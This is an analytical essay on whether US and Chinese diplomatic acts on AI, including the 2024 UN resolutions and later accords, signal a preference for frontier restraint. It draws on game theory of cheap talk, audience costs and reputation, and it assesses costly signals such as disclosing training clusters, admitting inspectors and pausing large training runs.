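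According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, the American delegate said when introducing the text that AI posed many existential challenges. The preamble lists milder risks, including discrimination, false information, wider gaps between rich and poor countries, accidents, and misuse by malicious actors. It doesn't list loss of human control over advanced systems.

In the Chinese resolution, the Assembly asks richer states to help poorer ones build their own AI through training courses, joint laboratories, technical assistance and technology transfer. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. One stated aim is to accelerate innovation. The resolution's only requirement with a deadline is a report from the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face.

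Both resolutions apply only to civilian AI. The American one defines its subject as systems "in the non-military domain", and the Chinese one explicitly excludes military development and use. This left out the uses that the two governments would have found hardest to discuss.

Taken literally, some of the requests would work against a government that seeks the lead, because sharing technology helps others catch up. Negotiators dealt with this by adding the phrase "on mutually agreed terms" to the language on technology transfer in both resolutions, so an owner who doesn't like the terms can refuse. Other requests apply only "where appropriate" or in line with national priorities. With these qualifications, the United States could keep its controls on chip exports and still sponsor a call to share technology.

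The American resolution, which both governments sponsored in 2024, already included some of the cooperation on testing that Bessent offered in November 2026. It encouraged testing before deployment and the sharing of best practices on AI, "including advanced artificial intelligence systems". Two and a half years later, officials were describing much the same thing as a goal.

### Joining late

American officials said in March 2024 that they had been negotiating their resolution for about three months. Chinese diplomats held four rounds of consultations with member states on theirs, according to China Daily. Neither country was an original sponsor of the other's resolution. China became a co-sponsor of the American resolution in the ten days between its draft and its adoption, and the United States became a co-sponsor of the Chinese resolution in the last six days before its adoption.

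By then the wording was final or nearly final, and a late sponsor knew what it was endorsing. An early sponsor takes a slightly larger risk, because the text may change and its name helps persuade others, while a late one adds its name to a long list. American sponsorship still mattered to Beijing as publicity. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked Washington for its "positive role" in the whole process. His words suggest that American diplomats joined the negotiations well before the United States signed on, which would have given them a chance to remove anything they disliked.

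The sequence looks like an exchange of favours. If China had not co-sponsored the American resolution in March, the United States would have found it easier not to co-sponsor China's in June. A government that wants to lead has strong reason to make that trade, since it gains its rival's endorsement and only has to add its own signature in return.

### What each side gained and what it paid

The United States got a UN resolution that used its own wording. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" came from the title of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and the drafters of the Chinese resolution then used it too. Officials who later negotiate rules or technical standards can point out that the whole General Assembly has accepted the phrase.

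China gained standing with developing countries, which make up most of the Assembly. Fu told reporters that China had acted because the gap in AI between the developed North and the developing South was widening. China later hosted a high-level meeting on the subject with Zambia, which had sponsored both texts from the start. Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" only in international development cooperation. American and European diplomats had probably resisted anything stronger.

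So each government was mainly trying to win over third countries. This affects what can be inferred from sponsorship, because the separating condition compares the cost of an act with the benefit of being believed by the rival. A government that wins goodwill in Africa and Latin America by sponsoring a text has a reason to do so even if its rival learns nothing.

The costs were small. Fu used the same appearance to attack a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said the American measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, using the language of the resolution the United States had just sponsored. That was embarrassing, but American officials justified the rule on national security grounds, and the resolution leaves out military matters. The Treasury issued the final rule in October 2024.

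Co-sponsoring the 2024 resolution exposed China to criticism on human rights. China endorsed a paragraph that opposes AI that violates those rights and affirms that people's offline rights apply equally online, while running the world's most extensive system of internet censorship. But the UN Human Rights Council had already adopted the sentence about online rights without a vote in 2012. No UN body decides which AI systems break the 2024 resolution, so nobody can formally find China in breach of it.

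### What political scientists learn from UN votes

Since the Cold War, scholars have used votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate what governments want. One simple method is to count how often two states vote alike, but the result changes with the Assembly's agenda. If the Assembly votes on the Middle East more often one year, the United States will seem to have moved away from most of the world even if no government has changed its mind.

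*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) separates changes in states' positions from changes in the resolutions they vote on. It places states along a line that largely reflects how close each is to the American-led international order. Each resolution has a dividing point on the line, and states on one side are likely to vote yes while those on the other are likely to vote no. The Assembly passes many resolutions year after year with the same wording. The model keeps the dividing point fixed for these, so it treats a change in a state's vote as a change in the state's position.

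A resolution that every state accepts is nearly useless for estimating how their positions differ. If five states have positions of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a resolution that divides them at 0.5 separates the states at 1 and 2 from the others. A resolution with a dividing point of −5 puts all five on the same side, whatever their order. Every state accepted the two AI resolutions, so the model, which uses recorded votes, would get no information from them about how the United States and China differ.

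Häge and Hug pointed out in 2016 that a measure built only on recorded votes makes governments look more opposed than they are, because those votes are the contested cases. Counting consensus texts as agreement corrects the estimate of how much states agree overall. On that measure, the two AI texts add two points of agreement between the United States and China, but they add the same two points between every other pair of members.

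Sponsorship offers a partial remedy because governments choose whether to sponsor, even when nobody votes. *Beyond Roll-Call Voting* (Seabra and Mesquita, 2022) uses sponsorship as further evidence of how states behave in the Assembly. The sponsor lists for the two AI resolutions do differ, with 19 governments sponsoring only one and 39 sponsoring only the other. These differences reflect diplomatic alignment, and neither list separates governments by their willingness to limit AI.

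### Washington changes its vote

In late 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea put forward a separate Assembly resolution on military AI that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Biden administration voted for it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. Fu had said in July that China was in "broad support" of the idea.

The General Assembly adopted a successor resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It provided for informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against. China neither voted against nor abstained. On the same day, the United States also voted against resolution 80/23 on nuclear command and against a resolution on autonomous weapons, on which China abstained. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first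 resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. No result for a 2026 vote on military AI seems to be public yet.

The American delegation told the First Committee that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and that the military resolution risked being a first step towards a global governance regime. The Geneva exchanges could not have controlled anything, so the objection was to what they might lead to. The delegation welcomed discussion of the subject outside the UN.

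The two texts differ, so the comparison is less clean than one between the repeated resolutions that Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten rely on. But a few days of talks in Geneva are too small a change to account for a switch from yes to no, and the American explanation was about the UN's role in general.

In March 2025, less than a year after sponsoring its 2024 resolution devoted to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United States also told the Assembly that it "rejects and denounces" those goals. It faced no visible penalty. The other 122 sponsors had no legal claim against it, and few American voters knew that the resolution existed. Trump had campaigned against Biden's policy on AI and revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office, so some of his supporters probably approved of the reversal.

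### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In August 2025 the Assembly set up a panel of 40 scientists to assess evidence about AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. The resolution again passed without a vote, although the American delegation could have forced one. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered in October, called such efforts "counterproductive". When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two states to oppose them.

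China backed both the panel and the dialogue, in keeping with its long-standing view that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its support was also a cheap signal, because the panel produces assessments but cannot regulate, and the dialogue is a place for governments to talk. China could support both even if it sought the lead in AI, and doing so would improve its standing with states that Washington had annoyed.

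Where a government prefers to discuss AI is also a poor guide to whether it wants to limit AI. The Trump administration rejected working through the UN and then agreed to a dialogue with Beijing. An American government that wanted restraint might do the same if it thought a deal between the two leading powers was more likely to work than one among 193 countries. The votes show that Washington changed its mind about the UN, but not whether it ever wanted to limit frontier AI, under Biden or Trump.

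### Type shift

Models of signalling usually assume that a government's type stays the same while its rival draws conclusions from its behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what happens when the type changes, in the context of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten their survival. This differs from frontier restraint, since a government could make that promise and still build the most advanced AI. But what Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem* applies to both. A signal that would be credible from a government with fixed preferences may not be credible from one whose preferences can change.

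They give two reasons why a state's preferences might shift. Its decision-makers can be replaced, or the same people can come to want different things. The second is especially worrying in their case, because a leader with modest aims may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. They distinguish this from a *power shift*, in which the state's preferences stay the same but it becomes strong enough to act on them.

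Numbers show how quickly even a very good signal loses its value. Take the costly act that raised an observer's estimate from 30% to 84%. Suppose, as an illustration, that each change of government brings an even chance that the new leaders share their predecessors' preferences, and an even chance that they have formed their own, with the original 30% probability of preferring restraint. The observer should then estimate:

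| Who is in office | After the costly act | After the cheap pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government that sent the signal | 84% | 31% |
| Its successor | 57% | About 30% |
| The government after that | 43% | About 30% |

The costly act still gives the observer some information after two changes of government, though much less than it did at first. The pledge gave hardly any to begin with. Biden's co-sponsorship of the Chinese resolution resembles the pledge, so Chinese officials lost very little information about US restraint in frontier AI when he left office. They did lose what had been fairly good evidence of Washington's attitude to the UN.

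A change of leader is a smaller problem in China, where Xi has been in power since 2012. An American observer can reasonably assume that he approved both the 2024 sponsorships and the 2026 dialogue. But his own aims could still shift. Chinese companies have grown much more capable in that time, and if they caught up with their American rivals, Xi might value a lead more than he did when it looked out of reach. Yoder's argument about rising powers raises a similar worry, though in his version the aggressive intentions were there from the start.

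For Chinese officials assessing Trump, the end of his term in January 2029 matters more. An agreement that depended on his personal preferences would need to achieve its purpose before then or bind his successor. The 2024 co-sponsorships did not bind Trump. He could disregard them without withdrawing them, and they remain on the UN's lists. By contrast, the 2024 law on human control of nuclear launches stayed in force when he took office.

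## Whether low-cost statements can still be informative

Agreements to hold talks, the Lima pledge and the UN resolutions all turned out to be weak evidence about frontier restraint, for much the same reason each time. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An act tells an observer something about a government's type only if one type is more likely than the other to perform it.
2. The US–China accords cost either type very little.
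3. So both types were about equally likely to join them.
4. So the accords should barely change an observer's estimate of either government's type.

Step 1 follows from Bayes' rule, and scholars of signalling mostly take it for granted. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) applies it to AI companies, arguing that a company's declaration can't by itself signal good intent, because such declarations would first have to be reliably correlated with good conduct.

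The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. A statement can be free to make, yet a particular type of government would still avoid it because of how the listener will respond. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, illustrates this with two cases. In one, a sender pays $100 to send a message. In the other, the message is free, but the listener responds by taking $100 from the sender. Game theorists call only the first a costly signal, although the sender ends up $100 poorer in both. So even if the accords were cheap, an observer still has to ask whether the consequences of joining them would hurt a lead-seeking government more than a restraint-preferring one.

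### Partly shared interests

Sometimes a speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs but doesn't know how able she is. If she is able, she will enjoy the demanding job and be bored by the easy one. If she isn't, the demanding job will make her miserable. She therefore tells the truth, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

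*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only somewhat. The following example is adapted from *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of teaching slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In it, an AI system in China has malfunctioned. Beijing knows how much danger this poses to the United States, but Washington knows only that the danger is equally likely to be 0, 4, 8 or 12. Washington wants its precautions to match the danger exactly. Beijing also wants Washington to be safe, but it would like 3 more units of precaution than the danger calls for, perhaps because precautions slow American laboratories.

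Beijing can't credibly report the exact level of danger. If the danger is 0, Beijing wants 3 units of precaution. Telling the truth leads to 0 units, which is 3 too few, while claiming a danger of 4 leads to 4 units, which is only 1 too many. So Beijing would exaggerate, and Washington would stop believing its figures.

Suppose instead that Beijing says either "minor", when the danger is 0, or "serious", when it is 4, 8 or 12. Washington responds to "minor" with 0 units and to "serious" with the average, 8. If the danger is 0, Beijing tells the truth, because 0 units is 3 too few for it and 8 units is 5 too many. At every higher level of danger, "serious" gets Beijing closer to what it wants, so it tells the truth there as well. The vague message is credible because Beijing can't exaggerate slightly, and exaggerating a lot would leave it further from what it wants than telling the truth.

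This stops working if Beijing's interests diverge further from Washington's. If Beijing wanted 5 extra units, it would say "serious" even when there was no danger, because that would get it 8 units, 3 more than it wanted, while telling the truth would get it 0, 5 fewer than it wanted. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that the speaker reveals only the range that the truth falls in, and that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

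The result favors the accords in one respect, because it implies that vague diplomatic language can still be informative. The United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidents and in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, so when officials from either country describe such a danger, the other side has some reason to take them seriously.

Low-cost statements can't show whether a government prefers restraint or seeks a lead, because both types want the rival to think they prefer restraint. Similarly, workers of any ability want to seem able when the demanding job pays more. Wolitzky notes that if a speaker always wants the listener to take the same one of two actions, nothing the speaker says can be informative. The two countries' shared interest in avoiding disasters doesn't change this, because it gives a lead-seeking government no reason to admit that it seeks a lead.

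### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

But both governments talk and then both act, so talk could also help them coordinate. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together.

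In a *prisoner's dilemma*, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two colleagues work on a joint project. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Each gets 1 more by slacking, whatever the other does, so neither would keep a promise to work hard. Two governments that each seek a lead in AI, but prefer mutual restraint to a race, are in this position.

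Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint are in an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt. If two hunters both go after a stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts the stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects to be believed will want to keep it. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who has decided on rabbits would still like her partner to chase the stag, which gives her 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise conveys nothing. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of his argument but suspected that talk would help the hunters anyway.

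The temptation is larger in the AI example. A government that prefers restraint but has decided to push on because it distrusts its rival would gain 5 by persuading that rival to hold back, if it valued its own lead at 8 and a race at 3.

Neither Washington nor Beijing knows which of these games it is in, because that depends on the other government's type. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models this situation with two governments that each decide whether to build new weapons. In a version with made-up numbers, both governments get 0 if neither arms. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses 100, and one that arms alone gains 1. Arming also reduces a government's payoff by an amount that only that government knows, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90.

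About 1.1% of governments have an arming cost below 1. These are the lead-seeking governments, which arm whatever the rival does. The other 98.9% would prefer that nobody armed. A government with a cost of 2 faces a 1.1% chance that its rival is lead-seeking, in which case staying unarmed would lose it 100. Arming would probably also gain it 1. The expected benefit of arming is therefore slightly more than 2, so it arms. Now 2.3% of governments arm, which makes arming worthwhile for those with costs up to 3.3, and so on. After 25 rounds of this reasoning, every government arms.

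Then Baliga and Sjöström let each government announce, at no cost, that it is a dove or a hawk. Everybody wants the rival to stay unarmed, so one might expect everybody to say "dove". In the equilibrium they found, governments sort themselves differently. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

| Cost of arming | Share of governments | What they say | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
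| Below 17.9 | 20% | Dove | Arm (lead-seeking governments are in this group) |
| 17.9 to 21.7 | 4% | Hawk | Hold back if the rival also says "hawk", otherwise arm |
| Above 21.7 | 76% | Dove | Hold back if the rival also says "dove", otherwise arm |

The middle group says "hawk" because it cares most about not being caught unarmed. A government that says "hawk" always knows what its rival will do, whereas one that says "dove" may face a rival that also says "dove" but arms anyway. The middle group's choice also protects the other governments. The fear that led every government to arm spread from each government to those with slightly higher costs of arming. It can't spread this way among the governments that say "dove", because the middle group's absence leaves a gap between those with low costs and those with high costs.

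Without talk, no pair of governments avoids the arms race. With it, both hold back in 58% of pairings, though in another 30% one of them arms against a rival that trusted it. How well this works depends on how many governments are lead-seeking, which in the model depends on the gain from arming alone:

| Lead-seeking governments | Pairs that both hold back, without talk | Pairs that both hold back, with talk |
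| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | None | 93% |
| 1.1% | None | 58% |
| 5.6% | None | 39% |
| Over 10% | None | This pattern of messages breaks down |

So costless statements can prevent a race when lead-seeking governments are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 governments, the observer gives each one a 70% chance of being lead-seeking, which is far too high for this result to apply.

Even when talk prevents a race, it doesn't show which governments are lead-seeking. Both the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments send the friendly message, so hearing it rules out only the hawks in between. In the example, it raises the probability that a government is lead-seeking from 1.11% to 1.16%.

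Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of both kinds of dove. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler didn't intend to respect the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union were both sincere when they signed the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

### A reputation for honesty

Sartori (2002) argues in *The Might of the Pen* that a state caught bluffing communicates less effectively for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. Adversaries therefore often have reason to be honest with each other, even without voters to punish them for lying.

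There is some evidence for reputations of this kind. In the online security magazine War on the Rocks, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo mention research showing that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. Trager also thinks states have cared about a reputation for keeping their word, though he lists several scholars who doubt that such a reputation makes their signals credible. A critic of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in another War on the Rocks article, still accepted that a state's overall record probably affects how others assess its threats and promises.

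If both governments guard their reputations for honesty, joining an AI accord is informative only when a government seeking a lead in AI would have to lie to do so. Such a government probably believes that AI risks need discussing and that humans should control nuclear weapons, so it could affirm both without lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats costless talk and verifiable evidence as two ends of a continuum. Statements move away from the costless end as they become more precise and easier to check, and most of the AI accords are near the costless end.

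A more precise accord from 2015 shows both the value and the limits of reputation. Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. This was also only a pair of statements, but companies could discover that Chinese hackers had broken in. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun in 2014, before the announcement. By late 2018, a US National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what it had agreed to.

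If US officials believed that, they still made new accords with Beijing in 2023. Chinese officials have a similar complaint about the United States, which in 2018 abandoned the Iran nuclear agreement that both countries had helped negotiate. Either the loss of reputation was small, or neither side had relied much on the other's word.

Reputations may also fail to carry over between subjects. Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, finds that a state doesn't gain a reputation for resolve that influences later challengers if its willingness to fight is very likely to differ between disputes. Her model is about threats, but if promises work similarly, a government's honesty about trade or hacking would be weak evidence of its honesty about AI, where the two governments may think much more is at stake.

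### Why threats are easier to believe than assurances

Trager explains how private statements can inform without relying on reputation. In 1876 Russia asked Germany how it would respond to a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it couldn't guarantee its neutrality. German voters didn't hear the reply, and its wording was too guarded to put much of Germany's reputation at stake, yet Russia afterwards expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

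Trager argues that a threat is risky because the listener may believe it. A threatened state may build up its army, find new allies or strike first. A state that cares little about the issue is less likely to make the threat, because it doesn't want to provoke these responses. In his model, some highly resolved states also keep quiet so that the other side won't prepare.

An assurance makes the listener relax, which helps a government that is seeking a lead. The mechanism that makes private threats credible therefore does not discourage such a government from making friendly statements.

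Unfriendly statements may deserve more attention than friendly ones. When Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, he risked making Beijing less willing to hold back, which a government that preferred restraint would rather not do. But he said it on American television, where a Treasury secretary from either kind of government might want to sound tough. The same words in a private meeting, with no domestic audience to impress, would be better evidence that the government was seeking a lead.

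### Who would punish a broken promise?

A public pledge is a costly signal if voters or allies would punish a leader for breaking it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counts AI policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies among the ways governments can tie their hands. On that view, step 2 of the argument is false for several of the accords.

In 2007, the political scientist Michael Tomz published the best-known experiment on audience costs. He asked 1,127 American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back by force, but then didn't. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group, even though the outcome was the same.

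A survey can't show whether this affects leaders in a real crisis. In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard studied historical crises and found little sign of it. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to leave themselves a way out, and the public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched earlier words. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018) likewise notes that many people assume the public cares about reputation costs, but there is very little direct evidence that it does.

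The president in Tomz's experiment also broke a threat, whereas an AI pledge would be a promise of restraint. Two later experiments, one of them by Quek, found that the public punishes leaders who break promises to hold back. But Yoder reports that Makito Takei and Philip Paolino failed to replicate those results in 2023. Yoder adds that the experiments depicted acute crises, not the long process of convincing a rival that one's intentions are benign.

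American voters might be more likely to punish a president for breaking an AI pledge than for reversing most other concessions to a rival. Some people in both parties oppose the unchecked building of data centres, and some voters might be angry if Trump abandoned a limit on AI. But they would probably be just as angry if he had never promised one, in which case the promise adds nothing to the political penalty. He also can't run for president again. Companies and hawks in Congress would welcome the reversal, and nobody could easily show that he had broken a pledge of "joint guardrails" while its content remained undefined.

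It is less obvious who could punish Xi. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats face audience costs too, because party elites or generals can remove a leader who embarrasses the country. Her argument applies best to regimes where those elites can coordinate, and worst to those built around one man. China was a fairly good example of collective leadership, but it has become a much weaker one since Xi abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and purged many senior officials.

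Jessica Chen Weiss found a different source of audience costs in Chinese nationalist protest. Chinese leaders allowed angry demonstrations after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but prevented them in 2001 after a Chinese fighter jet and an American spy plane collided. Allowing protests signals resolve, because they are hard to stop and a leader who then backs down looks weak. Preventing them can signal reassurance, because it weakens a leader's nationalist credentials at home. Weiss's mechanism depends on people wanting to protest, and so far the Chinese public hasn't shown that kind of passion about limits on AI.

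A hawkish audience could also make a conciliatory act informative before anyone breaks a promise. Yoder discusses Yarhi-Milo's proposal that leaders can reassure a rival by negotiating in secret, because they would suffer at home if the talks leaked. But insincere leaders run the same risk, so it has the same weakness as a sunk cost.

### What people do in laboratories

People in experiments often respond to cheap talk differently than theory predicts. Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter ran a game in 2011 in which one player defended a market or territory against a series of possible entrants and could threaten them at no cost. The threats deterred entrants in the early rounds. Players who had made a threat also became more willing to fight, though a free threat gives a purely strategic player no reason to do so.

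Game theory can help predict when talk will be useful. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich had people play three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken. Some players received messages from their partners, and others saw what their partners had done in the previous round. Messages worked better than past actions in the games where theory predicts that messages are credible, and worse where it predicts they aren't.

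Farrell and Rabin also observe that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. If people are reluctant to lie, a Chinese statement carries some information, but if they are merely credulous, it may reassure officials in Washington while carrying none.

If a fifth of the lead-seeking governments that would otherwise sign the pledge from the earlier example refused because signing would mean lying, 504 of the 700 would sign instead of 630. With the 285 signatories that prefer restraint, the total would be 789, and a signature would raise the probability that a government prefers restraint from 30% to 36%, rather than to 31%. Reluctance to lie would therefore make a signature somewhat more informative, but only if the pledge was specific enough that signing it in bad faith would be a lie.

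It is also unclear how far the results apply to governments. Participants in experiments decide alone, with small sums at stake, while a ministry can spend several weeks wording a statement and have lawyers check that it is technically true.

### What small accords can do without revealing preferences

An accord can be worth making even if it reveals nothing about either government's type. It can create *common knowledge*, meaning that each side knows something, knows that the other knows it, and so on. This matters most in an assurance game, where a government that prefers restraint may press ahead only because it doubts that the other will risk holding back.

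In the earlier example, a government that prefers restraint held back only if it was more than 60% confident that its rival would do the same. That confidence is the probability that the rival prefers restraint multiplied by the probability that a rival with that preference acts on it. If these probabilities are 84% and 60%, the chance that the rival holds back is about 50%, so the government does not hold back. If a joint announcement raises the second probability to 80%, the chance rises to about 67% and the government holds back, even though it has learned nothing about whether its rival prefers restraint. But if the first probability is only 30%, an announcement that changes only the second cannot raise the chance above 30%.

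Small accords also supply wording for later texts, as the Lima affirmation did for resolution 80/23. Negotiators save time when they can start from a sentence both governments have accepted. This makes a future agreement on limits slightly easier to write, if the two governments ever want one.

The most ambitious claim for small steps is that they lead to larger ones. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States reduce Cold War tension through a series of small conciliatory acts. It would announce each act in advance, carry it out whether or not Moscow responded, and invite Moscow to reciprocate, while keeping its ability to defend itself.

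Low-cost first steps may have helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach a more substantial agreement in 1963. In June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet government welcomed his speech and said it would stop making strategic bombers. The two sides agreed to set up a hotline that month and signed the test ban treaty in August. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied these exchanges, pointed out that the opening moves gave up little, because American scientists still had plenty of data from earlier tests to work through and the Soviet Union was probably about to phase out the bombers anyway. But the fright of the Cuban missile crisis the previous October may explain both the opening moves and the treaty.

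Andrew Kydd's models of trust show when a small step also reveals something. Two states cooperate on a minor issue first and go on to a more important one only if neither cheats. A lead-seeking government has to decide whether to cheat at the first step or wait for the second. Suppose it would gain 7 from being trusted at the second step, as in the earlier example, and there is a 50% chance that the process lasts that long. Waiting is then worth 3.5 on average, so the government will cheat at the first step, and reveal itself, only if cheating there is worth more than that. If cheating there is worth 2, it will cooperate at the first step and cheat at the second.

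The first step must be neither too small nor too large, since an honest government must be able to bear the loss if its partner cheats. Between these limits, good behaviour is evidence that a government is honest. The less confident a lead-seeking government is that the process will last, the smaller the first step can be. This may be relevant to the US and China, which often suspend talks with each other.

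The AI accords so far are too undemanding for compliance to show whether a government is seeking a lead, because a lead-seeking government would gain nothing by cheating on them. It could keep them all for years and still race at the first opportunity to gain a lead.

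## What a costly signal of frontier restraint would be

An act would reveal more about a government's intentions than the accords have only if it held back frontier AI, and if doing so cost a government seeking a lead more than one that prefers restraint. Researchers have proposed several acts that might qualify. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have tried any, although both have imposed large costs on their own companies for other reasons.

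### Early proposals

CSET published an early list of costly signals for AI, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, in October 2023, about three weeks before the Woodside summit. The list sorts its examples by the four mechanisms. It classes licensing and registration rules for AI algorithms and spending on testing facilities as sunk costs. It treats long-term monitoring of AI systems and accounting for the AI chips in data centres as installment costs. Research on more interpretable models is listed as a reducible cost, presumably because better models eventually repay the money.

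A government trying to lead in AI would want to do some of this anyway. It needs models it can understand and testing facilities that catch faults, because faulty models are less useful. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting models to behave as their developers intend. Governments and companies would pay for much of that research anyway, so paying for it signals little.

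CSET's three case studies covered military AI, American promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' decisions about releasing language models. The second shows that a signal can be costly without being relevant to frontier restraint. By tying AI to human rights and privacy, Washington risked a breach with partners that don't share those values and exposed itself to charges of hypocrisy, but neither risk indicates whether it would slow its own laboratories.

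The company cases come closer to being costly signals. Anthropic, an American AI company, had a version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. By waiting, Anthropic lost a head start with customers that it could not recover. But it held back only the product, not the research behind it, so a company that wanted the most capable models could have done the same. A government also can't take credit for a company's delay unless it ordered the delay.

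### Publishing what the clusters train

A government could publish the location of every large computing cluster on its territory and describe what each one is training. This would be a sunk cost, because the government couldn't take the information back, and each update to the list would add an installment cost.

A government seeking a lead in AI would give up little by disclosing only the locations of its frontier training clusters. These clusters can draw hundreds of megawatts of power, and satellites can photograph them, so the rival probably knows about most of them already. The government would give up more by disclosing its training plans, because the rival would learn how far ahead the government's companies were and when to expect their next advance, and any surprise the government was counting on would be lost.

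Publishing the list would also harm an honest government. Saboteurs and hackers could use it whatever the government's intentions, and a rival that discovered it was further behind than it had thought might speed up. Patell and Guest see a similar danger in reforming the rules for secret weapons programmes, since new safeguards for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that governments choose whether, how and through which channel to reveal a capability. Giving the list to the rival in confidence would keep it from other countries' hackers, but the rival could still use it against the clusters.

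The simplest way to cheat is to leave a cluster off the list. A government could also describe a training run as ordinary service to customers. Patell and Guest, drawing on earlier research, separate two claims that a rival would need to check: that the systems it knows about are as described, and that no others exist. Checking the second might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule out secret data centres.

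### Admitting inspectors

Foreign inspectors could check both claims. Admitting them is an installment cost, because they may learn secrets for as long as they stay. It also ties the host's hands, because expelling them would publicly warn the rival.

The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles limited what inspectors could see. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while their Soviet and then Russian counterparts watched one in Utah. They monitored what left the factories but could not move freely inside. Inspectors of AI clusters might similarly count chips and record how long the chips ran, without the inspectors reading any code.

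How much a lead-seeking government would lose from inspections depends on whether the inspectors have a limit to enforce. If they don't, either type of government can build as fast as it likes, and both would lose about the same from having their secrets exposed. If they do, a lead-seeking government also loses the option of breaking the limit quietly.

Such a government might train its best model at a hidden site, rent chips in a third country, or alter a model after the inspectors had approved it. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. If the government no longer wanted to hide its violations, it could expel the inspectors. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear device less than four years later. Other governments could at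 least see from the expulsion that something had changed, although they failed to prevent the test.

### Capping or pausing the largest training runs

A verified cap or pause would be the most relevant signal, because it is itself frontier restraint. A pause carries an installment cost, meaning the government loses more progress each month the pause lasts.

In September 2026 Trump claimed that the United States led China by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half, as CBS News reported. If he was right and China kept up its pace, an American pause of three months would use up between a sixth and a quarter of the lead. A lead-seeking president might accept that loss if it persuaded Beijing to slow down. A pause of a year would be much more convincing because it could use up the whole lead, but it would also frighten an honest president, for whom a Chinese lead is the worst outcome. An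 honest president could instead pause for a month at a time and continue only if China did the same, but each month would use up so little of the lead that a lead-seeking president could copy him.

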